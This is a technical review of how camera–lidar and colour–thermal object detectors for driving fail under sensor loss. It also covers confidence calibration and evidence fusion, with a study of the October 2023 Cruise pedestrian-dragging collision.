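Even a well-trained camera branch can be useless if the layers after it were never trained without lidar. BEVFusion stacks its camera and lidar maps and passes both to the same later layers. In the training data, an empty patch of the lidar map usually meant empty ground, so these layers may have learned to treat it as evidence against an object. When the lidar fails, the whole map is empty, and the layers may miss objects that the camera branch picked up.

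Partial damage can spread because a layer that mixes each square with its immediate neighbours carries a corrupted feature one square further in every direction. After four such layers, the corruption can affect squares 1.6 metres away on a 40-centimetre grid. Dong and colleagues, who tried BEVFusion on their own vehicle, call this feature leakage. The camera features for a pedestrian may be good and still reach the output layer mixed with bad lidar features.

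An experiment by Wen and colleagues helps separate the two problems. They used simulated driving data in which several vehicles share their features. The table gives AP for vehicles, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 70%. "Random dropping" means removing one modality's features at random during training.

| Training | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
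|---|---|---|---|
| Branches trained together | 94 | 1 | 0 |
| Together, with random dropping | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Branches trained separately first | 95 | 26 | 0 |
| Separately, with random dropping | 95 | 94 | 45 |

Separate training gave the network a competent camera branch, but the network still detected nothing with cameras alone until its fusion step had been trained on examples without lidar. Using those examples without separate training made the results worse. The network in the first row had a problem beyond modality dominance, because it barely worked with lidar alone either. Wen and colleagues tested their own design in a simulator, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

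### Removing the lidar

Yu and colleagues based their tests on failures they collected from real driving. In one recording made in rain, a black car returned almost no lidar points, while a white car beside it returned the usual number. They also noted that some vehicles carry only a front-facing lidar, unlike the cars used to record public datasets. They simulated seven such problems on nuScenes and Waymo data.

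The three fusion detectors tested scored 0 on both datasets when they received no lidar points, while DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9 mAP on nuScenes. When five of the six cameras were missing, TransFusion fell only from 66.9 to 64.4, but MVX-Net dropped from 61.0 to 17.5, so it depended heavily on both sensors.

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the RoboBEV benchmark, reports smaller losses for missing lidar, 89% of mAP for BEVFusion and 95% for TransFusion. The models kept some accuracy because Xie and colleagues left in all the camera images and the lidar points within 45 degrees of straight ahead on either side, a quarter of the full circle. Removing every lidar point had reduced the scores to zero, which left nothing to compare.

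BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 7.9 mAP in this test, roughly what one would expect if it worked normally in the remaining quarter of the scene and found nothing elsewhere. For example, a detector whose precision stays at 0.9 until it has found 75% of objects scores about 64 under the nuScenes rules, which leave out the first 10% of recall. If that detector can find objects only in one quarter of the scene, and objects are spread evenly, its recall stops at 19% and its score drops to about 9. A camera-only version of BEVFusion scored 35.6.

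NDS understates the loss. It fell only from 71.4 to 33.4 because half of the score measures the quality of boxes that match an object, and the few remaining boxes were fairly accurate.

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested more recent detectors on nuScenes. The table gives the detectors' mAP scores.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
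|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| TransFusion | 66.8 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.8 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 |
| Cross Modal Transformer | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |

Their camera-only detector reached 32.6, so the images contained enough information for about half of BEVFusion's normal score, but BEVFusion used none of it. In a separate test, Essl and colleagues measured a similarly low 1.1 mAP for BEVFusion without lidar.

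The first four detectors fail in the same way despite their different designs. The Cross Modal Transformer still works with cameras alone, but MultiCorrupt could not establish whether the detector's design or its training with missing sensors made it robust. SparseFusion also keeps its branches nearly separate but scores zero, which suggests that separate branches are not enough without training with missing sensors.

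### Modality dropout

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which withholds one sensor's data from some of the training examples. The Cross Modal Transformer was trained with both sensors' data for half of the examples, only the images for a quarter and only the lidar points for the remaining quarter. On the image-only examples the lidar branch cannot reduce the error, so the camera branch gets a full training signal.

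When Zhang and colleagues applied these proportions to BEVFusion, its score without lidar rose only from 0.0 to 12.1. Its score fell from 66.9 to 56.1 with both sensors and from 56.2 to 44.1 without cameras. This is probably because the same later layers now have to process three kinds of input, and weights that work well for a map with lidar features work poorly for one without them.

However, dropout does not always reduce accuracy this much. Essl and colleagues also trained their modified BEVFusion with missing sensors, but kept its earlier layers fixed. Their model averages the two maps, so its later layers receive input of the same size whichever sensor is missing. It scored 67.4 with both sensors, slightly more than their standard BEVFusion, and 20.0 with cameras alone. The way Zhang and colleagues trained their simple dropout version may therefore partly explain its poor result.

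Training on a wider range of failures also has limits. When Yu and colleagues retrained MVX-Net on all their simulated failures, its average score on camera failures and misalignments rose from 44.3 to 49.1, but its average on lidar failures fell from 26.4 to 24.6.

### A separate camera path with learned weights

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Grace-BEV, combines dropout with two additions to the network. It processes each frame as follows.

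1. One path uses lidar to place the image features on the BEV map. A second path places them using depth estimated from the images alone, so it still works when the lidar does not.
2. A small network called a router computes averages and maxima over the lidar features and turns them into a number α between 0 and 1. The detector mixes the two image maps in that proportion: F = αA + (1 − α)B, where A is the map that uses lidar and B the one that does not.
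3. The detector stacks this mixture with the lidar map. A gate then multiplies every value by a learned weight between 0 and 1, which can reduce the influence of damaged lidar features in one area and leave others alone.

Training has three stages. The first trains the camera path alone, starting from a detector already trained on images. The second trains the router and the gate with modality dropout while the paths stay fixed. The third trains the whole network, again with dropout, in very small steps. This order is meant to ensure that the camera path learns to detect objects before the network can come to rely on lidar.

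The table shows what happened when they left parts out. All versions except the first use modality dropout.

| Version | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, ordinary training | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion with dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Router but no gate | 67.2 | 28.5 | 56.0 |
| Gate but no router | 67.5 | 15.5 | 57.8 |
| Router and gate, three stages | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
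| Same network, trained in one stage | 41.6 | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| Same network, camera stage skipped | 23.4 | 2.1 | 21.8 |
| Same network, camera path started from scratch | 64.2 | 17.6 | 55.1 |

The full version gains 12.2 points over simple dropout with both sensors and 20.7 without lidar. It also has the router and the gate, so staged training alone does not account for these gains. Only the training differs among the last three rows, and their results suggest that staging is essential for this design. But a network that scores 23.4 with both sensors working, far below the 56.3 of the lidar-only detector CenterPoint, may simply have had too little training. The normal schedule is only seven passes through the data and relies on a camera path that starts out trained.

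The router's average α falls only from 0.81 with both sensors to 0.49 without lidar, so the lidar-guided map still makes up nearly half of the mixture. Zhang and colleagues caution that α is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability, which limits its use as an alarm. Without lidar, setting α to 0 by hand gave 31.6 mAP, only 1.2 points less than the router.

These results come from the Grace-BEV developers' own tests on simulated failures. Grace-BEV is also not the best detector in their comparison without lidar. The Cross Modal Transformer reaches 37.8, and two extensions of it, MoME and MEFormer, reach 40.6 and 41.0, although all three have about twice as many parameters. Grace-BEV's advantage is that developers can add it to a BEVFusion-type detector while barely slowing it down.

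None of these remedies helps much when both sensors lose the object. In the heaviest simulated snow, which degrades both images and point clouds, BEVFusion scored 0.5 and Grace-BEV scored 2.5.

### Switching to a camera-only model

These measures may be unnecessary when a lidar fails completely, because the car could easily detect the missing data and switch to a separate camera-only model. The camera-only detector of Zhang and colleagues scored 32.6 mAP, almost the same as the 32.8 that Grace-BEV scored without lidar. Switching would require memory for a second model, but it would not change the main detector's accuracy.

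Partial loss is harder to handle because neither model is a good choice. The next table compares the mAP of BEVFusion, the camera-only model and Grace-BEV under different kinds of lidar damage.

| Lidar damage | BEVFusion | Camera-only model | Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points at all | 0.0 | 32.6 | 32.8 |
| Only the front 120 degrees left | 20.2 | 32.6 | 41.1 |
| Four beams left of 32 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 46.9 |
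| Objects lose their points at a rate of 0.5 | 34.3 | 32.6 | 59.9 |

A car that could always choose the better of the first two models would still score 8.5 points less than Grace-BEV with a restricted view, 5.7 less with four beams and 25.6 less when objects lose their lidar points. Switching to cameras discards the good lidar data that remain, while staying with BEVFusion wastes the images wherever lidar data are missing. The Cross Modal Transformer scores 41.7, 52.4 and 64.8 on the same three kinds of damage, so the advantage of using both sensors does not depend on Zhang and colleagues' design.

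The software would also have to detect when to switch to the camera-only model. It could easily detect a missing sector and use the camera-only model for that direction alone. Missing points from the black car in the rain would be harder to detect, because the lidar returns a normal number of points from the road, the buildings and the white car, and the gap where the black car stands looks like free space. Yu and colleagues simulated this by deleting all the lidar points on each object with a probability of one half. CenterPoint, which doesn't use cameras, lost 50% of its score. TransFusion had undamaged images of every deleted object but made almost no use of them, and it lost 48%.

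Other detectors use images to fill such gaps, to very different degrees. Dong and colleagues removed the lidar points from a 90-degree sector. A detector that got no help from its cameras would be expected to lose about a quarter of its score or slightly more. BEVFusion lost 21%, the Cross Modal Transformer 13% and SparseFusion 54%. Scores from different studies are hard to compare, however. Dong and colleagues measured 12.1 mAP for BEVFusion under severe beam loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 41.2 with four beams left.

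A system would not need to switch if it ran the camera-only model all the time and merged its boxes with those of a lidar detector. Yu and colleagues recommend this approach, called late fusion, wherever a jointly trained network falls below their minimum standard. The camera model could then report the black car even if the lidar detector misses it. But the merging software would have to follow the "either" rule to keep that box, and that rule produces extra false alarms. Yu and colleagues also note that the three modules take effort to maintain and are difficult to train together. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested a late-fusion detector, so their results do not show whether it would handle partial loss better.

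### Pedestrians without thermal contrast

A network that depends on one sensor can also make errors when both sensors are working properly. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so people usually stand out against a cooler background, day or night. Some detectors for surveillance, rescue work and driving combine thermal cameras with ordinary colour cameras.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, noticed that the training data for such detectors include hardly any pedestrians visible in colour alone. Pedestrians are visible to both cameras by day and mainly to the thermal camera at night. Nearly every pedestrian label therefore coincides with thermal contrast, and a network can learn that a shape without it is not a pedestrian. But a firefighter's heat-insulating clothing or a window can hide a person from a thermal camera. Kim and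 colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of test images of such cases. In one pair, an existing detector misses a firefighter who is plainly visible in colour.

A check for dead or damaged sensors would find nothing wrong here, because the thermal camera correctly records how little heat reaches it. The cause is the training data, not the competition between branches seen with camera and lidar. Even if both branches learned equally fast, the network would still learn from that data that pedestrians always look warm.

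The direct remedy is to add the missing kind of image to the training data. Kim and colleagues deliberately left it out, to find out whether a different training method could compensate. Their network computes three scores, from the fused features (m), the colour image (r) and the thermal image (t), and combines them as

Y = log(σ(m) × σ(r) × σ(t))

where σ converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. For a firefighter these values might be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.05. Their product is 0.027, so the thermal score alone rules out a pedestrian. (These values are invented.) If the colour and thermal scores disagree, the method subtracts the result that the network would give for the thermal image with the other inputs blanked out. Provided that this second result uses the same formula, σ(t) appears in both and cancels. The decision then rests on 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the thermal image counts only through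 the fused features.

Kim and colleagues report that their method generalises well to the new images. *MSCoTDet* (2024), a later detector that adds language models, scored 67.3 AP on the same test after training on the FLIR dataset, at least 10.2 points more than the other methods compared. It scored 57.7 after training on another dataset, CVC-14, so changing the training data made almost as much difference as its 10.2-point lead over the next-best method.

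## Wrong answers given with high confidence

A detector makes a confident misclassification when, for example, it places a box correctly around a firefighter but labels it "traffic cone" with a confidence of 0.97. This differs from a miss, which adds no entry to the detector's list of objects, and from an uncertain error, in which the label is wrong but the confidence is lower, such as 0.45.

When one sensor misses an object, another may still detect it. If the detector mislabels a person as a fixed object with a confidence of 0.45, the driving software can slow the car until later frames settle the label. At 0.97, the software accepts the label and plans as if the person will never step into the road. No standard score separates confident errors from uncertain ones. In practice, the boundary is the score at which the software starts acting on a label without further checks.

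### Measuring confidence calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is correct, so that about 90% of the boxes it scores at 0.9 are correct and about 60% of those it scores at 0.6. As an invented example, suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 in clear weather and 88 are correct. The gap between score and success rate is 0.02. In fog it outputs another 100 boxes with the same score, but only 60 are correct, so the gap is 0.30. Software designed to handle the 10 wrong boxes per hundred that the score implies would receive 12 in clear weather and 40 in fog.

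The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over the whole range of scores. The tester sorts the detections into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b, n is the total, acc_b is the share that is correct and conf_b is the average confidence. With only the one bin above, the ECE is 0.02 in clear weather and 0.30 in fog.

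The average can hide the dangerous errors. If the detector also outputs 300 foggy boxes with a score of 0.3, and 90 of them are correct, their accuracy matches their score and the ECE falls to 0.075, although the boxes scored at 0.9 are as unreliable as before. Mixing weather conditions has a similar effect. If 95% of the boxes scored at 0.9 come from clear weather and 5% from fog, 86.6% of them are correct. The gap between score and accuracy is then only 0.034, which gives little indication of how the detector performs in fog.

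ECE also excludes missed objects, because an object with no predicted box isn't in any bin. If the fog completely hides 50 more pedestrians, the ECE stays the same. A detector could get a perfect ECE by outputting only three easy boxes, each with a confidence of 1, so testers have to report recall as well.

The measure was designed for classifiers that give one answer per image. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the MultiCorrupt study, uses two versions adapted to detection. The detection expected calibration error, D-ECE, replaces accuracy with precision, so a box counts as correct if it matches a real object under the nuScenes distance rule. The location-aware version, LaECE, scores each matched box by its position. A box whose centre is d metres off scores 1 − d/2, down to zero at 2 metres, and a false detection scores zero.

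If all 60 correct boxes in the fog are half a metre off, each earns 0.75, the average over the 100 boxes is 0.45, and the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.45. The same position error in clear weather increases the gap from 0.02 to 0.24, although the scores there match the success rate almost exactly. LaECE is therefore stricter than a measure that treats confidence as the probability that the box is right, because it also penalises position error. Neither version counts missed objects.

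### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier might distinguish pedestrians from posts by width alone. It computes a raw score s = 20 × (w − 0.3), where w is the width in metres, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It gives sensible pedestrian probabilities of 0.02 for a post 0.1 metres wide and 0.98 for a person 0.5 metres wide. But it gives a stack of pallets 1.5 metres wide a probability of more than 0.9999999999. No pedestrian in the training data was that wide, but the score depends only on how far the width is above or below 0.3 metres, so the pallets score higher than any person.

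Most neural networks end by converting a raw score into a probability. Many are also piecewise linear, so once an input moves past the last bend near the training data, the score keeps rising or falling in most directions. The probability then approaches 1 or 0 instead of returning to 0.5.

Training makes a network's scores more extreme even after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, because higher confidence still reduces the error. The usual error for an example is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. A pedestrian with a raw score of 4, for example, has an error of 0.018. Doubling all the weights in the last layer would raise the score to 8 and cut the error to 0.0003 without changing any predicted class.

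Training on background gives detectors some protection against confident wrong answers. The network learns from walls and bushes in the recordings to give low scores to many shapes that are not target objects, perhaps including pallets, but this works only for backgrounds similar to the recorded ones. If the output layer also forces the probabilities of the known classes to add up to 1, an unfamiliar kind of object can get a high score for one of them because the network has no way to reject them all.

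Rain or fog that weakens the features often lowers a detector's scores and makes it miss objects. But a detector makes a confident error only when its data resemble something that isn't there. For example, a dense cluster of droplet echoes can look like a solid object in front of the car.

### How far detectors' scores drift

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues measured how well confidence matched precision on nuScenes for two detectors with the same query-based design, one using only cameras and the other only lidar. They compared clean scenes with the ten MultiCorrupt corruptions at all three severities. Corruption raised the camera detector's D-ECE from 8.6% to 13.0% and the lidar detector's from 15.5% to 22.5%, an increase of about half in each case. The lidar detector was far more accurate on clean data (54.5 mAP against 38.3), but its confidence scores were less reliable. Its reliability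 diagram, which plots precision against confidence, shows that it was overconfident on clean data.

These averages probably understate the problem at high confidence, because they mix mild and severe corruptions and include many low-scoring boxes, with cut-off scores ranging from 0.05 to 0.60. In a separate test, the camera detector had a D-ECE of 10.1% when trained on the Boston scenes of nuScenes and tested in Singapore.

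Neither of those detectors fuses sensors, but *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) examines one that combines colour and infrared cameras to find drones. At scores around 0.55, the infrared detector was overconfident and the fused ones were underconfident, while at scores near 1 all of them were well calibrated. The paper warns that nearly every image in its test contains a drone, so a model that is usually right will look well calibrated almost automatically. A detector that outputs 0.95 every time and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its score doesn't help identify which 5% are wrong.

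The same paper therefore also tests whether uncertainty estimates can pick out the errors. It uses the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. The fused class uncertainty scored 0.63 to 0.68, and the detector's estimate of its own position error scored 0.74 to 0.75. The position estimate did better because most errors in this test were badly placed boxes on real drones. The class uncertainty could do better on errors such as a pedestrian labelled as a bag, where the box might be placed accurately.

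### Combining two scores of 0.9

A second sensor that agrees should raise confidence, but by how much depends on whether the two sensors' errors are independent. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a pedestrian from two sensors, and pedestrians and non-pedestrians are equally common, then for independent errors the combined probability is

p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Combining two scores of 0.9 as if the sensors' errors were independent gives 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. If the sensors always make the same errors, the second one adds no information and the combined score should stay at 0.9.

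The cases in between follow from treating a fraction β of each sensor's errors as shared, as for the double misses in fog.

| Share of errors in common | Correct combined probability | Wrong when both report a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.988 | 1 in 82 |
| A tenth | 0.978 | 1 in 46 |
| Half | 0.942 | 1 in 17 |
| All | 0.900 | 1 in 10 |

Software that assumes independence outputs 0.988 in all four rows. Its combined score can also be more overconfident than the sensor scores it is based on. Suppose both sensors output 0.9 in fog but each is right only 60% of the time. Even with independent errors, the correct combined probability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. A single score of 0.9 implies a 10% error rate when the real rate is 40%, four times as high. The combined score of 0.988 implies a 1.2% error rate when the real rate is 31%, about 25 times as high.

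Mid-fusion networks don't use this formula. They can in principle learn that camera and lidar often err together, but only for the conditions in the training data. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, point out that existing networks weight features by their content, not by the physical condition of the sensor that produced them. Strong features from a damaged patch of image can therefore carry as much weight as equally strong features from an undamaged one.

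### Confidence that rises when data are removed

A fused classifier can also become more confident after losing a sensor. In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed one modality at a time and measured how often confidence in the top class rose. They tested classifiers on datasets of birds, animals, faces, handwritten digits and malware, not road detectors. With one method, CPM-Nets, confidence rose in 2.8% of cases on the bird data and 44.4% on the animal data. With another, MIWAE, it rose in 12.5% to 39.2% of cases.

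Ma and colleagues attribute this to classifiers that rely on only part of their input. The favoured modality differed from one example to the next, so giving one modality less weight throughout would improve some scores and worsen others. They instead added a penalty to the training error:

penalty = max(0, confidence without the modality − confidence with it)

The penalty is zero when confidence falls or stays the same. It reduced the 44.4% figure to 29.0% and the 39.2% figure to 8.4%. When one modality of the bird data was very noisy, the penalty raised one method's accuracy from 71.2% to 81.1%, although results varied widely between runs.

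Ma and colleagues' principle that confidence should never rise when a modality disappears is too strict for single objects. Suppose the camera gives a probability of 0.9 that an object is a pedestrian rather than a post, and the lidar gives 0.3. The independence formula combines these into 0.79. If the lidar then fails, the software should return to 0.9, because it has lost the evidence against a pedestrian. More data reduce uncertainty on average, but a particular piece of data can rightly increase it. A rise in confidence is therefore suspicious when the removed sensor agreed with the answer, but may be correct when it disagreed. The rates that Ma and colleagues report include both kinds of rise.

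### A pedestrian, a pole and a bag

Disagreement between sensors can produce a worse result than misplaced agreement. Some fusion software combines evidence with Dempster's rule, which belongs to Dempster–Shafer theory. Each source distributes a total weight of 1 over the possible answers, or over sets of answers when it cannot distinguish between them. The rule multiplies the weights of every pair of answers from the two sources, discards pairs that contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

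m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K)

The sum covers all pairs B and C whose overlap is exactly A, and K is the total weight of the contradictory pairs.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rule in 1984 with an example about two doctors. In a road version of his example, the camera network gives 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "bag", and the lidar network gives 0.99 to "pole" and 0.01 to "bag". The two agree only on "bag", with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 99.99% of the weight as contradictory and scales up what remains. "Bag" therefore ends up with a weight of 1, although each network gave it only 0.01.

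One reply is that the zeros cause this result. A weight of zero means that an answer is impossible, so if the camera has ruled out a pole and the lidar has ruled out a pedestrian, a bag is the only answer left. But no sensor can rule out a pedestrian with certainty, so suppose that each network gives 0.001 where it gave zero, and 0.989 where it gave 0.99.

| Answer | Camera | Lidar | Product | After scaling |
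|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.000989 | 0.476 |
| Pole | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.000989 | 0.476 |
| Bag | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000100 | 0.048 |

The result is now an even split between pedestrian and pole, which reflects the conflict fairly well. R Project's *Zadeh Example* reworks the medical version and gets a similar answer, about 0.495 for each of the two main diagnoses and 0.01 for the third. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* credits R. Haenni with a well-known 2005 reply to Zadeh.

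The reply helps less if the networks are overconfident. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, but it can output 0.000001, and using that value instead of 0.001 gives "bag" 0.98 again. "Bag" ranks highest whenever the small value is below about 0.0001, and scores that extreme are common in networks trained to reduce −log p. Ordinary multiplication of probabilities gives the same results here, so switching to another theory of evidence is not enough to help.

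*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* rejects the rule more generally, arguing that it cannot handle conflict between sources and that a single source can determine the result. It favours the PCR5 rule, which divides each contradictory product between the two answers involved, in proportion to their weights. In the original example with the zeros, PCR5 gives almost exactly 0.5 each to pedestrian and pole and 0.0003 to bag.

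Dempster–Shafer theory's own remedy is to give some weight to "any of the three". If each network moves a tenth of its weight there, Dempster's rule gives 0.47 each to pedestrian and pole, 0.01 to bag and 0.05 to "any". The engineer has to choose how much weight to move, and the right amount depends on how reliable the sensor is at that moment.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the recorded data, and Cruise (2024) published the findings with redactions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the published timelines into one. The table separates what the sensors recorded from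 what the software inferred, with times in seconds from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Recorded by the sensors | Inferred by the software | Action of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | Pedestrian and Nissan in view | Two paths that could meet, but no collision between them | Kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian | A pedestrian, correctly | Held about 28 km/h |
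| −2.0 to −0.3 | Pedestrian on the Nissan, then thrown off | A pedestrian in some frames only | Sped up slightly |
| −0.25 | An obstruction in the lane | Occupied space | Steered and braked |
| 0 | Only her raised leg visible to the lidars used for tracking | A collision from the side | Hit her at 30 km/h and ran over her |
| 1.8 | Her legs in a side camera's image | No acceptable stopping place yet | Stopped, then moved off 0.05 seconds later |
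| 3.8 to 5.8 | One wheel spinning against her legs | A fault in the car's motion | Began to stop |
| 8.8 | Her legs still in the image | No person under the car | At rest after dragging her 6 metres |

The detail about the raised leg comes from Exponent's report, as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian*.

Exponent concluded that losing the pedestrian label made no difference after the impact, because the software responds to any collision with a non-vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The harmful error was in the object's tracked position, which did not match the pedestrian's actual position and contributed to the software's conclusion that something had struck the side of the car. The software's response to a side collision was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and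 could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it looked for another place to stop.

The public evidence does not establish what confidence, if any, the software assigned to its classification of the impact as a side collision, so the case is not a measured example of overconfidence. It does show the danger of a confident error, because the software acted on one wrong conclusion within a twentieth of a second of stopping, even though camera images of the pedestrian's legs were available. Exponent's report states that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would have investigated before moving.

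Even a well-calibrated score might not have justified the manoeuvre. Suppose that standing still unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and driving on with a person underneath does 1,000. Moving is then the better choice only if the probability of a person under the car is below 0.1%. A side-collision score of 0.95, or even 0.99, would not be enough. (The units are invented, but any reasonable ratio leads to a similar conclusion.)

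Exponent calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before the first impact would have avoided it, but concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have managed this. Koopman argues that a computer could have braked in time, and that a pedestrian stopped in traffic and then hit by a neighbouring car was warning enough to slow down earlier. He also notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, which makes the collision an example of functional insufficiency.

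In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software, and NHTSA listed 950 vehicles with the affected versions. According to the recall notice, a car might pull over after some collisions when it should stay put, including collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground ahead.

### Recalibration under shift

The simplest way to correct overconfident scores is temperature scaling. After training, engineers divide every raw score s by a constant T, the temperature, before converting it into a probability:

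p = 1/(1 + e^(−s/T))

Temperature scaling adjusts a detector's confidence by dividing its raw score s by a constant T before converting it to a probability. Developers choose T so that the probabilities fit a separate set of labelled data. An unadjusted probability of 0.9 corresponds to s = 2.2. In clear weather, 88% of boxes with that score are correct, so T should be 1.10. In fog, the adjusted probability is still 0.88, but only 60% of those boxes are correct. Correcting this would take T = 5.4, which would also lower the probability to 0.6 in clear weather, where it should be 0.88. No single value of T suits both conditions, and the method doesn't detect which one applies.

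Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a step function instead of a single constant, so it can lower scores around 0.9 and leave those around 0.3 alone. But it still fits that function to data from one set of conditions. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted both methods on clean data, then applied them to corrupted data. The table gives D-ECE in per cent.

| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
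|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling, all classes together | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Temperature scaling, each class separately | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression, each class separately | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Same, adjusted for unfamiliar features | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

On corrupted data, isotonic regression by class still reduces the error by 43% for the camera detector and 69% for the lidar detector. The paper describes the corrected scores on this data as close to those of the uncorrected detectors, which is true for the camera detector with a single temperature but not for isotonic regression by class. A correction fitted in good conditions can therefore still help in bad ones, but it works less well there. For the lidar detector, the error that remains after correction is nearly four times as large on corrupted data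 as on clean data.

The last row shows the paper's own method, which models how densely the training data cover the features of each query, using only queries that led to correct detections. If a new query lies in a thinly covered region, the method adjusts the correction to lower the confidence. On corrupted data, this improved the best existing correction only slightly. It helped more in the move from Boston to Singapore, where it reduced the camera detector's D-ECE from 5.1% to 3.6%. The paper tests two density models. The more elaborate one takes 9 milliseconds for a batch of queries on a data-centre processor, and the simpler one takes 0.6 milliseconds with nearly the same results.

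Engineers can also train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting weights and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried six networks on clean nuScenes data. The D-ECE was slightly worse than for a single uncorrected network, at 9.1% for the camera and 16.0% for lidar, and the camera detector's mAP fell from 38.3 to 33.2. They blame the step that merges the networks' boxes, which lumped together neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. This is weak evidence against ensembles of image classifiers, which have no boxes to merge, and the study gives no ensemble results on corrupted data. Even with better merging, six networks trained on the same recordings may all learn to read the same cluster of fog echoes as a car, and the ensemble would then show little doubt about a false detection.

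Evidential methods train one network to output an amount of evidence for each class as well as a probability. With K classes and evidence e_k for class k, a common version uses

p_k = (e_k + 1)/S and u = K/S, where S = Σ (e_k + 1)

and u is the uncertainty. For three classes and no evidence at all, every probability is one third and u is 1. With 27 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and none for the others, p is 0.93 and u is 0.1. If the 27 units split evenly between "pedestrian" and "pole", each gets 0.48, and u is still 0.1. The network can thus distinguish a lack of evidence from a conflict, which an ordinary probability cannot express.

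*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) lists uses in lidar processing, localisation and road segmentation, and names low computing requirements and the ability to fuse evidence from several sources as the main advantages. But an evidential network learns from its training data how much evidence to output, and nothing in the formulas makes it output less in fog. It can therefore assign 27 units of evidence to the wrong class, just as an ordinary network can give the wrong class a score of 0.97.

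Tao and colleagues address this by training on data with known damage. Their software adds eight kinds of simulated fault to camera recordings and five to lidar recordings, and maps how badly each pixel or grid cell is affected. The network learns to predict that damage as an uncertainty for each cell, and the fusion step gives uncertain cells less weight before combining the sensors. If mud covers one corner of a lens, the fusion step relies less on that corner but still uses the rest of the image. Tao and colleagues report better driving than with ordinary fusion when one or both sensors degrade. They tested the system in the CARLA driving simulator with simulated faults. They measured how well the whole system drove, but did not measure whether its confidence in each detected object matched how often such detections were correct.

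## Objects the detector was never taught

A detector trained on the ten nuScenes classes has no label for a sofa lying in the road, so it may call the sofa a car or output nothing. Such objects are rare on any single journey, but in the United States road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year from 2011 to 2014, according to figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

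### A lorry, a costume, a sofa and a plastic bag

Engineers call many surprising objects "unfamiliar", but the word covers three different gaps in training:

- The object is an unusual example of a known class. The detector has the right label but learned it from examples that look different.
- The object is of a kind absent from both the labels and the recordings.
- The object appeared in the recordings, but nobody drew a box around it. The network therefore learned to treat it as background.

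An overturned lorry is an unusual example of a known class. The lorries in the training data were upright, but this one has its roof or underside facing the sensors. Similarly, a person in an inflatable dinosaur costume is an unusual example of a pedestrian. If the software reports only an "unknown object", the planner lacks the information that the person may walk into the road.

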